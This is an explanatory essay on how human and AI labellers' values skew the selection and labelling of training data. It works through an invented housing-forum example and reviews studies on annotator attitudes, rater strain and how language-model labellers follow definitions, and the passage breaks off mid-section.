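# How labellers' values bias the choice of AI training data, and how to detect and reduce their influence

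## What a labeller decides, and for whom

AI models learn much of what they do from examples. A *labeller* is a person or AI system that chooses, labels or ranks those examples, and an *AI labeller* is a language model doing that work. Labellers work for a *client*, the person or body that commissions the data or the finished system and sets its purpose. The client often works through a *supplier*, a firm that recruits and manages the labellers. The client's written instructions are the *brief*. No brief covers every case, so labellers sometimes have to use their own judgement, and their values can then affect what they decide without anyone intending it.

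Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications on the quality of labelled data and interviewed ten researchers who had labelled data themselves. They define labelling broadly, as sorting items into categories, evaluating them (scoring an essay, or picking the better of two AI answers) or producing new material such as captions. They also found that teams make many of the decisions by default and seldom write them down, so it helps to follow one project step by step.

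### The housing example

In an invented case, a discussion site wants a model that promotes "constructive" posts by moving them up the page, where more readers will see them. The *pool*, meaning all the material that training examples could come from, holds 100,000 posts about a local housing dispute, half arguing for building the homes and half against. The labeller has a view on the dispute. The brief calls for constructive posts and equal treatment of both sides, and contains little else.

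The client is only one *stakeholder*, meaning anyone with an interest in how the system behaves. The others include the labeller, the supplier, the site's owner, its users, and the residents who never post but will live next to whatever the town builds.

Most of the difficulty is in defining "constructive". Saltz, Jalan and Acosta (2024), in *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity*, written at Google's Jigsaw unit, define a constructive comment as one that makes specific or well-reasoned points which add to a reader's understanding, without disrespect or provocation. Dencker, Karg and Enevoldsen (2026), in *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations*, look for a prosocial attitude: disapproval of hostility, comfort for someone under attack, reasoned criticism. A post that coolly quotes the traffic survey meets the Jigsaw definition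 but might not meet the second. Two kind lines to a neighbour who has just been attacked in the thread would meet the second but not the first. Existing research doesn't provide a neutral standard either, since the known markers of constructiveness come mostly from discussions in Western media, as *Examining Human-AI Collaboration for Co-Writing Constructive Comments Online* (2024) points out.

So the client's choice of definition can favour a side before labelling starts. If one camp argues from surveys and the other from neighbours' stories, the Jigsaw wording helps the first camp. *The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022) analysed 210 instruction texts that machine-learning practitioners sent to outsourced workers. It makes the strong claim that the arrangement of instructions, managers and interfaces determines what a dataset can reflect and what it erases.

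"Equal treatment" is also ambiguous. It could mean applying one standard to every post or choosing the same number of posts from each side. These give the same result if both sides write constructive posts at the same rate. Otherwise, the labeller has to choose between them without guidance from the brief.

### Gathering the pool and choosing from it

The client's engineers or the supplier usually decide what enters the pool, and usually before a labeller has read anything. For example, the dataset of Dencker and colleagues holds 7,388 pairs of a comment and the text it answers. Most of the English pairs are tweets about American politics, from a collection built around 2,839 users who later took part in a survey. About a thousand more come from Reddit and Gab, a far-right platform, where an earlier team had searched with hateful keywords. The Danish tweets exclude official and celebrity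 accounts. These choices are all defensible, but each changes what counts as a typical comment in the data the model learns from.

Subtler choices, such as how to sample the data, also matter. *Discussion quality diffuses in the digital public square*, a 2017 study of Facebook comments, used 23 raters to judge 100,000 comments sampled in proportion to how often people viewed them. The sample therefore reflects what Facebook users saw rather than what they wrote. On the housing site, a pool sampled this way would carry over whatever the old ranking favoured.

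The labeller then chooses which material to use for training. The *selection rate* is the share of a given kind of material in the pool that gets chosen, and the *skew* is the gap between a viewpoint's share of the chosen data and the share the brief calls for. *Unleashing the Power of Data Tsunami* (2024), a survey of the field, breaks any selection method into a function that scores each item and a rule that picks items using the scores. For the housing posts, the score might be the labeller's sense of how constructive a post is, and the rule might be to take the highest scorers. A client can write the rule into the brief, but the score depends on the labeller's judgement, which their views about housing can influence.

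Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, released both the pool of text and the mix chosen from it for the first stage of training their open language model. The pool held 9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and the mix about 6 trillion, so at least a third of the pool was left out. Nobody can read that much text, so developers use software to help choose. One common tool is a *filter*, a small model that learns from a labeller's scores and then accepts or rejects documents in bulk.

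A client might also ask whether it needs judgement here at all. A random draw keeps the pool's proportions, apart from chance variation, and prevents anyone's values from influencing the selection. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025) compared automated methods for choosing up to 2.5 million examples from pools of up to 5.8 million. Many recent methods did worse than random selection while using more computing power, though one method did well throughout. A random draw is of little use when most of the pool is junk or when the client wants examples that are rare in it.

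Choosing and labelling can go wrong separately. Suppose the labeller fills the "constructive" part of the dataset mostly with posts in favour of building, and passes over equally good posts against. Every label is correct, so a reviewer who checks them one at a time will find nothing wrong, because the fault lies in the omitted posts, which the reviewer never sees. For this reason, Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026), in their course notes *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, separate the questions of who labels, which items get labels, and whether the labels are correct. They also warn that "representative" means different things in different fields. Survey researchers want groups at their true frequency in the population, while machine-learning engineers often want equal numbers of each category and oversample the rare ones, so a brief that asks only for "a representative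 sample" is ambiguous.

### Labelling and ranking

Once the posts are chosen, labellers mark each one constructive or not. Dencker and colleagues gave their English comments to five Danish political science students aged 20 to 25. For the first 200 tweets, the students worked alongside researchers who revised the written guide and talked through disagreements. Even after training, and with a guide far more detailed than most briefs, agreement on "constructive" in the English tweets was only 0.45, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give.

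A figure like 0.45 doesn't show why the students disagreed. Harvey and colleagues list five possible problems. The labeller may not have followed the instructions. The instructions may not settle the case, or the item may not contain enough information to settle it. The answer may depend on the labeller's values and beliefs. Or the labeller may be the wrong kind, as when an AI answers a question meant to collect human preferences. Values have the most influence where the instructions don't settle the case. For example, if the instructions don't say whether sarcasm about the council counts as "disrespect", a labeller who thinks the council deserves it may well say no.

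Labellers can also rank answers, as in *preference data*, where they mark the better of two answers to the same prompt. The supplier or the project manager usually decides how to combine the labellers' judgements. Several of the people Harvey and colleagues interviewed thought some of their items were truly ambiguous, but reduced them to a single label anyway because the next step required one.

### Slips and leanings

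Majority vote is the usual way to combine labellers' judgements. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) points out that this method assumes labellers are equally reliable and make errors uniformly at random. That assumption fits tired labellers who click the wrong button, but not labellers whose views on housing affect their answers.

A little notation helps. Suppose labellers score how constructive each post is. Adapting the decomposition in Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, write labeller *i*'s score for post *j* as

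$$s_{ij} = t_j + b_j + d_{ij} + e_{ij}$$

Here $t_j$ is the score someone would reach by applying the brief fully, $b_j$ is a leaning that all the labellers share about posts of this kind, $d_{ij}$ is this labeller's own departure from the shared leaning, and $e_{ij}$ is a momentary slip. Averaging the scores of *n* labellers working independently shrinks the slips and personal departures towards zero, roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$. The average therefore approaches $t_j + b_j$, and adding more labellers does not remove the shared leaning.

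*The Science of Data Collection* (Eckman, Plank and Kreuter, 2024) compares labellers to survey interviewers, each of whom slightly influences the answers. With a few interviewers these effects bias the result, but with many they cancel out, assuming they average zero. Fifty labellers who all want the homes built would push the labels in the same direction, so their effects would not cancel out. The same is true of fifty runs of one AI labeller.

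Labelling more posts doesn't help either. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) observes that one labeller's judgements on different items are often correlated, so a leaning recurs across posts while random mistakes average out. Extra checking can make things worse. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026) prove in *JABER* that a quality-control system which treats each new judgement as independent evidence can become arbitrarily confident in a wrong label when the checkers share a persistent bias.

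Chew and colleagues studied 500 items from a language-logic task with no obvious political content, each labelled by four people. Some labellers departed from the consensus consistently more often than others, though differences between items accounted for more of the variation. The odds of a departure were about nine times higher on ambiguous items. That figure is probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers used the labels themselves to identify the ambiguous items, but it is consistent with judgement mattering most where the instructions give no clear answer. There is much more direct evidence that political and moral values in particular shift labels.

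*Value-driven bias* here means a systematic difference in choices or labels that comes from the labeller's values and not from the brief. The term needs a definition because researchers use "bias" in very different senses. *Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence research* (Jarrahi, Karami and colleagues, 2026) analysed the topics of 6,520 articles and found that some even treat bias as a statistical setting to tune. Systematic errors can also have other sources, such as a shared misreading of the guide or a language model's tendency to score everything higher than people do, an example from *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026). Because value-driven bias is defined relative to the brief, the same behaviour can be a fault in one project and the purpose of another. For example, a client who asks labellers which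 answer they personally like better wants labels that reflect the labellers' own values.

The subject here is the labeller who tries to be fair but still favours one side. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, note that opinions can end up unevenly represented in training data even when developers favour no group on purpose. A labeller who marks down opponents of the housing scheme in order to skew the model is breaking the agreement, which is a separate problem with the same remedies as sabotage. Both kinds of labeller can produce identical data, so a test that finds a skew doesn't show whether it was deliberate.

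### Four ways to train on the data

The client's engineers, or a model company, now turn the data into a system. They usually start with an existing model and *fine-tune* it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen dataset. Four methods come up repeatedly.

*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) trains a model to reproduce a target answer when given a prompt. For the housing site, the prompt is a post and the target is the labeller's verdict, so the model learns to imitate whatever the labeller chose and wrote.

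*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses in which a labeller has marked one as better, such as two written assessments of the same post. Training makes the model more likely than before to produce the preferred assessment and less likely to produce the other. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced the method and presented it as a simpler way to learn from preferences than reinforcement learning.

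*Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does use reinforcement learning, so the model learns from scores on its own answers. It writes several answers to the same prompt, and a scorer rates each one. The method subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's spread, then makes above-average answers more likely and below-average ones less so. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stresses, only an answer's standing relative to the others in its group counts. For mathematics, the scorer can be a fixed rule that checks the result, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes. No such rule exists for judging whether an answer is "constructive", so the score has to come from people, a model trained on their judgements, or an AI labeller, and it reflects the leanings of its source.

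*Distillation* trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A site that finds a large model too expensive to run on every post might have it label a sample, then train a small model on those labels. The teacher is then also a labeller, with any biases it learned from people the client has never met.

Developers often run several training stages in sequence. In *WildTrace*, Zhang, Liu and Wei (2026) rebuilt a realistic pipeline with 2.15 million question-and-answer pairs for SFT, then 260,000 preference pairs for DPO, then 170,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. Someone chose the material at each stage, so the question of whose judgement settled what the brief left open applies to all three.

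### The model in use

The finished model gives each new post a score, and the site's owner decides how to use it. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, the web page of a comment-scoring service, mentions feedback to people as they write, help for moderators, and filters for readers. The housing brief specified promotion, but not how far up the page a post should go or what score it needs. Even if nothing is wrong with the training data, an owner can also introduce a lean by setting a different threshold for one side. A tester can look for unequal scores with *matched pairs*, two posts that differ only in the side they take.

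A ranking can change how a page looks politically even if its definition mentions no party and its designers did not set out to help one. Saltz and colleagues showed American news readers ten comments from a politics article, either in the newspaper's own order or picked by a model's score for constructiveness. Readers of the constructive set rated the commenters as more favourable towards Republican voters (2.62 against 2.24 on a five-point scale), with no significant change for Democrats. The study used only one article and ten comments per group, so the result may not hold for other threads.

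The model's choices can also affect the next pool of posts. If the site gathers that pool by counting views, as the Facebook researchers did, it will draw most heavily on posts the model has already promoted.

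## How a person's values affect the examples they choose and label

Labellers' values can influence their choices most when the instructions don't settle the answer, but they can also do so when the instructions look complete. A labeller may search one part of the pool more thoroughly than another, or judge a post when the client only asked for a description of it. Labellers can also answer differently when they know an AI will learn from their answers. Researchers have tested some of these effects in experiments with thousands of items. Others are supported by interviews or remain untested hypotheses.

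### Filling the gaps in a brief

Suppose a client asks for photographs of people in formal clothes. The labeller has to decide whether a sari or a pressed school uniform counts. Most people would decide based on what people around them wear on formal occasions, and many wouldn't notice that they had made a decision.

In *How Data Workers Shape Datasets*, Scheuerman, Woodruff and Brubaker (2025) interviewed and observed people who collect and label images for computer vision, including freelancers and employees of outsourcing firms. The workers had to capture facts about human identity, such as demographic categories or items of clothing. Clients often expected quick, objective work and a huge, unbiased dataset. But the workers drew on their *positionality*, the view of the world that comes with a person's social position and experience, both when they collected images and when they labelled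 them. Where the client's instructions didn't address positionality, the results included unintended social biases.

According to Scheuerman and colleagues, these influences go beyond the difference between correct and incorrect answers. This makes them hard to catch, because a reviewer with an answer key can find only departures from the key, and there is no key for the sari. The study also traces the problem to people other than the workers. The people who write the instructions have social positions too, and some clients settle contested questions in advance. For example, instructions described in *The Data-Production Dispositif* force a choice between male and female.

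Interviews and observation are good at showing how a decision comes about, but they can't show how often it happens or how much it changes a dataset. This study also concerned images of people, while the housing posts are political arguments, though "constructive" is at least as open to interpretation as "formal".

How far a labeller's values skew the chosen data depends on how much the brief leaves open as well as on how strongly the labeller feels. In an invented example, each side of the housing dispute has 10,000 clearly constructive posts and another 10,000 that the brief doesn't settle. A labeller who supports the homes accepts all the clear posts on both sides, but 70% of the unsettled posts in favour and only 50% of those against. The chosen data then contain 17,000 posts in favour and 15,000 against, or 53% to 47%. If only 2,000 posts on each side were unsettled, the same acceptance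 rates would put the share in favour at just under 51%.

Clients seldom know how their labellers will judge cases that the instructions leave open. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022), a paper on documenting who labelled a dataset, observes that crowdwork platforms are often set up to make workers interchangeable. Clients tend to pick workers by quality scores and learn little about their knowledge or experience. A high score shows that earlier clients accepted someone's work, but not how that person would interpret a sarcastic post about the council.

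### Searching, noticing and turning work down

No labeller reads 100,000 posts with equal attention. They skim, search for likely words, and stop when they have filled their quota. Their views can affect how they search and skim in ways that wouldn't feel like favouritism. Someone who supports the homes probably knows the better arguments for them, and so knows which words to search for. They might also give up on an opposing post after one clumsy sentence, but read past a similar sentence in a post they agree with.

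This account is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. Scheuerman and colleagues found that workers' positionality affected what they collected as well as how they labelled it, which is consistent with the account. Experiments that isolate the searching step are hard to find. A good one would give people with opposite views the same pool and the same brief, then record what they searched for, opened and chose. Without records of the searches and opened posts, a researcher can't tell whether a labeller rejected a post or never saw it.

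Values also influence who does the work. Some of the workers in *Data Work in Egypt* (2026) turn down tasks on ethical grounds. One said, "I refuse tasks that contradict my morals." This is reasonable, and most people would want workers to have the option, but it changes who labels the data. If opponents of the housing scheme distrust the site and decline the job, supporters will produce most of the labels, and their shared leaning won't average out.

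### Attitudes and labels

Researchers have studied labelling more than choosing, partly because it is easier to compare people who have all labelled the same items. Sap and colleagues' *Annotators with Attitudes* (2022) is a standard reference. It showed that labellers' beliefs and identities influence which language they mark as toxic, in the summary given by Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's preferences.)

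In *A Mixed-Method Design Approach for Empirically Based Selection of Unbiased Data Annotators* (2021), Thakur, Caspersen and colleagues tried to find out which personal characteristics go with reliable labels. They hired more than 100 people from 26 countries through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to label 250 tweets about Brexit. The main question was whether a tweet contained inflammatory language. Other questions covered whether it advocated violence, hatred, discrimination or a specific policy, whether it complained about a characteristic of some "other", and its use of propaganda devices. Everyone took a short training course that included definitions.

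Before labelling, the participants filled in several questionnaires. These included the Symbolic Racism 2000 Scale, a common measure of racial attitudes, and a test of knowledge. They also included the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which covers what people consider morally important and which the researchers used to score "progressivism". The researchers then compared each person's labels with those of one Brexit expert, using a correlation that runs from −1 (complete disagreement) to 1 (complete agreement).

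Of 49 labellers split at the median score on the racism scale, the higher-scoring half agreed with the expert less on three of the four questions, though the difference on the main question, inflammatory language, was not statistically significant. Labellers with higher progressivism scores agreed with the expert more on all four. Scores on the knowledge test made no detectable difference to agreement.

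The study's ten knowledge questions covered the history of inflammatory speech and the American civil rights movement, so they tested little that would help someone interpret a tweet about the Irish border. The results therefore don't show that knowing about Brexit is useless for labelling Brexit tweets.

The bigger difficulty is that Thakur and colleagues treated one expert's labels as the truth, partly on the ground that someone who had spent a lot of time in Britain without being a citizen could take an unbiased view. But an outsider can have moral and political views too. If progressive labellers agree with the expert more, they may be reading the tweets more accurately, or they may share the expert's outlook, and comparing them with one person can't show which. A client who used this method to hire "unbiased" labellers would end up hiring people who resemble the expert. The study does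 support the more modest conclusion that people with different moral attitudes labelled the same tweets differently after the same training.

*Label from Somewhere* (2026) recruited 30 crowd workers aged 19 to 67, introduced them to the idea of positionality, and had them rate the fairness of material while writing down how their background affected their answers. Five later gave interviews. This design can bring out reasons that a label alone doesn't show, but it can't estimate how much those reasons affected the ratings, and people are sometimes wrong about why they gave an answer.

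Sharma and colleagues analysed existing preference data and found that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also summarise this work). Labellers seem to reward agreement even when told to choose "the more helpful answer".

### Describing an item and judging it

Asking labellers only about facts might keep values out of their labels. The housing brief could replace "Is this post constructive?" with "Does this post contain an insult?" and "Does it cite a source?" A fixed rule would then turn the answers into a verdict. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) tested this approach and found a problem with it.

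The researchers invented four sets of rules: a dress code for an office or school, a policy on school meals, a code for dogs in apartment buildings, and guidelines for comments in an online forum. Each rule depended on three features, such as whether a meal was high in sugar. For each setting, they took 2,000 images or short texts and split their participants into two groups. The first group said whether each feature was present, without seeing the rule, and the researchers counted a yes to any of the three as a violation. The second group read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then picked the features that justified their answer. Twenty people in each group labelled every item.

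The people who only described features produced more violations in all four settings, although logically the two methods should agree. The average gap was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. Only 3.5% of the comments received significantly different labels under the two methods, compared with 37.8% of the meals and 63% of the meals whose features people disagreed about.

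Some of the gap may arise because labellers answer three yes-or-no questions about each item, and one mistaken yes is enough to create a violation. If each question gets a mistaken yes 5% of the time, about 14% of blameless items will be recorded as breaking the rule. But this can't easily explain the whole result, because for 11 of the 12 features, people who knew the rule were also less likely to report that the feature was present.

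The researchers checked several other explanations. People who saw the dress code might have pictured an office while the others pictured a party, so the researchers gave a third group the context without the rule, for example that the clothes were for an office or school. This group's answers still differed from those of the people who judged the rule. Asking about compliance rather than violation made no significant difference, and neither did asking about the features first.

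That leaves the possibility that people gave close calls the benefit of the doubt when they were judging. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people take more care to avoid false accusations because a wrong verdict could harm someone, while a wrong description is only a factual mistake. They did not test this explanation.

The difference also appeared in trained models. The researchers trained one set of models on the feature answers and another on the direct judgements, then compared both with judgements on new items. The models trained on feature answers were less accurate and wrongly predicted more violations. Their average loss of accuracy was about as large as that from corrupting 20 to 40% of the training labels or discarding 50 to 95% of the data. For the forum comments, switching a small model to the direct judgements raised its accuracy by 5.5%, while replacing it with a larger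 model trained on the feature answers raised accuracy by only 2.1%. However, results for the comment models varied a lot from run to run, and the difference was not significant in some statistical tests.

The study did not examine partisan bias. The gap was largest for meals and dogs, where prejudice against a social group is unlikely to play much part, and the participants shared the leniency. Leniency becomes value-driven bias, in the sense used here, if a labeller departs from the brief by giving one side more benefit of the doubt than the other. The experiment provides little evidence about whether labellers do this. In a preliminary analysis of the comments, the violation rates of the two kinds of model differed by 13.5 points for comments mentioning men and 14.6 points for comments mentioning women, a small difference between the groups.

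Balagopalan and colleagues review older research on juries and legal reasoning that suggests how labels could come to favour one side. In studies by Holyoak and others, people who began with mixed impressions of the evidence shifted towards whatever supported the verdict they were forming. Similarly, a labeller who has already decided that a post about housing is unreasonable may be quicker to see an insult in it. Balagopalan and colleagues argue that this doesn't explain their own results, since their rules were simple and nobody had time to build up a case. Labelling long, heated threads is more like a jury's task.

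Factual questions leave labellers less to decide, but they can produce a model that is harsher than the people it is supposed to imitate. Questions about the rule match the model's eventual job, but they give the labeller's sense of fairness more influence. For systems that will enforce rules, the paper favours questions about the rule, with labels gathered under conditions that limit bias. That seems right when the client wants human judgement, though it makes the choice of labellers more important.

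### Knowing that the answers will train an AI

People may also change their answers because of what they want an AI to learn. The best evidence comes from three researchers at Washington University in St. Louis, who used the *ultimatum game*. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. A player who cares only about money should accept any offer above zero, but people often reject offers that seem unfair.

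In the first of two experiments in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) asked 213 people to accept or reject 24 offers of $1 to $6 out of $10. Half the offers came from an AI and half from another person. The researchers told 110 of the participants that their choices would train an AI they would meet in a later session, and showed them a reminder with a picture of a webcam in every round. The other 103 heard nothing about training. Those who thought they were training an AI rejected more of the unfair offers ($3 or less), while the two groups treated fair offers alike.

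That could be self-interest, since a fairer AI would make them better offers later. The second experiment added people training an AI that only others would encounter. They rejected unfair offers about as often as people training one they would encounter themselves, and both groups rejected more of these offers than the controls did. This time, both groups also rejected more of the fair offers, apparently because they were less willing to accept $4.

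Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) reported the same pattern across five experiments in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*. Each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. The researchers also brought people back to play again and told them that their answers would not train anything this time. Those who had trained an AI before still rejected more unfair offers, and the researchers conclude that the behaviour had become a habit. If that applies to paid labelling, telling an experienced labeller that a batch is "only a test" may not restore their ordinary judgement.

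It is less clear whether people do this deliberately. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) changed the game so that the AI would learn how to respond to offers. A player calculating personal gain would then accept low offers, both to get money immediately and to teach the AI to accept the player's own low offers later. Participants still rejected unfair offers. The researchers take this as a sign of intuition rather than calculation. It is evidence against calculation for personal gain, but someone who had carefully decided to give up money to teach the AI fairness would have behaved the same way.

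In the most recent experiments, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026, *Opting In?*) let people choose whether their data would train an AI and whether to read about how. Most agreed to the training, and most skipped the explanation. Those who agreed without reading behaved much like people who knew nothing about the training, while those who read the explanation rejected more unfair offers. In a second experiment, a long explanation had about the same effect as a short one. Because reading was voluntary, the readers may have cared more about fairness to begin with. Even so, awareness alone seems to have less effect than the earlier results suggested, perhaps because the earlier participants saw a reminder in every round.

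The game differs from labelling in important ways. It has no brief, so rejecting a low offer doesn't break any instruction. Players also had very little money at stake, because they received only 5% of the outcome of one randomly chosen round. Rejecting a $3 offer therefore cost them at most 15 cents. And nearly everyone recognises a $9 to $1 split as unfair, whereas people disagree about what fairness requires in a housing dispute.

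The game suggests that a label may record how the labeller would like an AI to behave, when the client wanted their opinion of the item. Professional labellers know that they are training AI, and some know what the system is for. A labeller who hears that the housing model will decide which posts the town reads first has a reason to think about the consequences of each label. In the game, people's choices shifted in the same direction. On a divisive subject, labellers' choices might shift in opposite directions, and the result would then depend on who the supplier had hired.

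### Change within one labeller

The same labeller may answer differently at nine in the morning than after six hours of reading abusive posts. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk call the labeller's current condition, including mood and attention, the *rater state*. They worry that sustained strain could push many labellers in the same direction.

Their paper proposes this as a hypothesis and sets out an audit to test it, but does not measure the effect. The documented strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, where people have worked through large volumes of violent material with little support. Strain could affect preference data if the same workers also do preference labelling, or if the preference tasks themselves involve subjects like self-harm. Public records don't show how often either happens, or whether it changes the labels.

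The specific prediction is that strained labellers will come to favour answers that offer immediate and unconditional comfort over answers that acknowledge a person's distress and then suggest what to do. The paper uses a simple model to show why this would matter. Let $p_0$ be the chance that an unstrained labeller prefers the comforting answer, $f$ the share of labels given under strain, and $\delta$ the amount by which strain changes that chance. The overall preference is then

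$$\bar{p} = p_0 + f\delta$$

If a fifth of the labels come from strained people, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to prefer an option, a 50% preference for that option becomes 53%. Averaging the labels doesn't remove this shift, just as it doesn't remove any other leaning that labellers share.

Shared conditions also make the shift harder to measure. Labellers who work at the same time, with the same material and the same manager, give answers that partly duplicate one another. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk illustrate this with 1,000 labellers in teams of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between teammates' answers. A standard formula from survey statistics divides the 1,000 by $1 + (200 - 1) \times 0.1 = 20.9$, which leaves the equivalent of about 48 independent labellers. All the inputs are assumptions, and the paper notes that the correlation among real preference labellers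 is unknown.

The most direct test would follow individual labellers and check whether their preference for comforting answers grows as they see more distressing material. The analysis would have to account for changes in the mix of tasks, the topics, the model version and the guide. If preferences stayed steady after these adjustments, the hypothesis would lose support. Only the companies and their suppliers hold the records this test needs. Outsiders can examine how finished models respond to people in distress, but a very comforting model might reflect what its developer wanted rather than a change in the labellers.

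Strain can skew labels even when labellers' values don't, if the work arrives in an uneven order. Suppose the housing labellers grow stricter through the day, and the supplier happens to send posts in favour of building in the morning and posts against it in the afternoon. The labels would then favour building even if every labeller were indifferent to the dispute. Someone who looked only at the finished data could easily mistake this for political bias.

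### Groups and individuals

Even if young people or city residents label differently on average, a client may not be able to predict an individual labeller's leaning from a registration form. Sometimes demographic information is a poor guide even for groups. When Thakur and colleagues ranked personal characteristics by how well they indicated agreement with the expert, place of residence came last, although one might have expected it to rank higher on a subject as tied to nationality as Brexit. The part of the moral questionnaire concerned with purity and sanctity came first.

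Santy and colleagues' *NLPositionality* (2023), which Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also summarise, found that language datasets and models align more closely with the judgements of Western, white, college-educated and younger people. This group pattern across large collections is a good reason to ask who has been missing from the labelling, but a client can infer very little from it about any particular young graduate.

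Two groups can differ in their average ratings even when group membership is a poor guide to how any one person will rate. Suppose homeowners rate posts against the housing scheme an average of 0.3 points higher than renters do, on a five-point scale, and ratings within each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. That difference is easy to detect with large samples. But if the groups are equal in size, group membership accounts for only about 2% of the variation between people, and a randomly chosen homeowner will give a higher rating than a randomly chosen renter only about 58% of the time. A supplier that excluded homeowners would therefore lose many fair labellers and keep many renters with strong views.

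Averages can mislead in the other direction too. A group split evenly between strong supporters and strong opponents of the scheme will look neutral on average, although hardly anyone in it is. If the supplier gives each post to only one member of the group, every label will depend on which kind of person received it.

Attitude questionnaires are a better guide to bias than demographics, but they also can't show whether a particular labeller is biased. The Brexit study compared averages for two halves of a sample, so some people with high scores on the racism scale may have labelled just as the expert did. Someone can hold firm views about housing and still apply the brief evenly, perhaps because they know their views and guard against their influence. To find out whether a labeller favours one side, a client has to look at that person's decisions on comparable posts from both sides, and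 at enough of them for a statistical test to rule out chance.

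## AI labellers and the filters trained on their scores

Replacing human labellers with a language model removes some of these problems. A model doesn't grow stricter through the day or lose patience with abusive posts. But if one model labels all 100,000 posts, any bias it has affects the whole dataset.

### From a definition to a label

To use an AI labeller, an engineer writes a prompt containing the client's definition, the post, and the permitted answers, such as "constructive" and "not constructive". The model computes a probability for each possible next word, and software records the resulting answer as the label. The engineer can also add a few labelled examples to the prompt, or ask for a score from 0 to 5 or a confidence rating.

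The definition is only one influence on those probabilities. In *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, the model learned to predict enormous amounts of text, including moderation policies, newspaper columns and arguments about what counts as offensive. It therefore has strong associations with a word like "toxic" before any client defines it, and those associations may not match the client's brief. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* (2026) gives the example of "you are awful at this", which may count as toxic in an online game because it insults another player, but may not under a definition of hate speech because it doesn't target a protected group.

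*Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* (2025) found that supplying a definition can make labels more accurate, but that models often rely on what they have already learned instead, more so in general tasks than in specialised ones. The housing brief may be prone to this problem because "constructive" is an everyday word with many meanings.

### How well the model's concept fits the client's

The most thorough test comes from *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026, presented at ICML). The paper evaluated nine models on five datasets of posts and comments from social media, games, news sites and forums, and added a sixth dataset as a check. Each dataset had its own definition of toxic, hateful or offensive content.

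The researchers asked each model to explain the concept in its own words, then used six text-comparison tools to measure how close the explanation came to the dataset's official definition. They call this closeness *definition-specific familiarity*, and it effectively measures how well the model's concept matches the client's.

Across 54 combinations of nine models and six datasets, models with a better fit labelled more accurately, once the researchers had removed the average differences between datasets. The correlation was 0.41 (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.62), so fit accounted for roughly a sixth of the remaining variation. Three measures of how well a model could reproduce the texts from memory showed no positive relationship with accuracy. The researchers note that the result is a correlation. They did not adjust for differences between models, so the correlation might arise because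 more capable models are better both at explaining concepts and at labelling.

The researchers then tested whether better prompts could correct the models' mistakes. Each model first labelled the texts with neither a definition nor examples, then again with the definition, with labelled examples, with both, and with prompts that software had optimised. The new prompts corrected only 34.8% of the initial errors. The share ranged from 27.8% to 44.2% across the models, and bigger models were not reliably easier to correct. Better prompts fixed about half the errors that a model had made with moderate confidence (60 to 70%), but about a fifth of those it had made with confidence above 90%. The researchers also tried a three-step conversation that added examples, then the definition, then a request to reconsider, which had fixed 18.7% of the errors by the end.

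These figures probably overstate how hard it is to correct the models with a prompt. An "error" here is a disagreement with the dataset's label, and some of those labels are mistakes or close calls that no prompt should make a model copy. But bad labels in one dataset probably don't fully explain the result. Casanova and colleagues repeated the analysis on a dataset designed to reduce a known bias in how people label comments about identity groups, and all nine models still corrected fewer than half their errors. The models are also well behind the best ones available in late 2026, which may follow definitions more closely.

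The last part of the study deliberately gave the models the wrong definition, taken from a different dataset. Narrow definitions, which required an attack on a group, made the models label too few texts as toxic, by 7 to 12 percentage points, while the two broadest made them label too many, by 9 to 13 points. Average accuracy fell from 82.0% with the right definition to 76.4% with the worst wrong one, although one wrong definition did slightly better than the right one.

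The models' reported confidence barely changed, averaging 87.0% with no definition and between 85.0% and 90.6% with the wrong definitions. Casanova and colleagues interpret this confidence as certainty about the answer given the instructions. That seems right, since a conscientious person working from the wrong rulebook would be confident too. A client therefore can't use high confidence to rule out a mistake in the brief, or a mismatch between the brief and the model.

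### Following the wording more closely than people do

In *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026) found that models react more than people to a change in the definition, although one would expect them to react less if they keep applying their own concepts. They studied four kinds of bias in news articles: linguistic, gender, political and contextual. For each kind, they took three different concepts from the research literature and wrote a short and a long version of each, making 24 definitions. Linguistic bias, for example, could mean loaded word choice, grammar that hides who did something, or demeaning labels.

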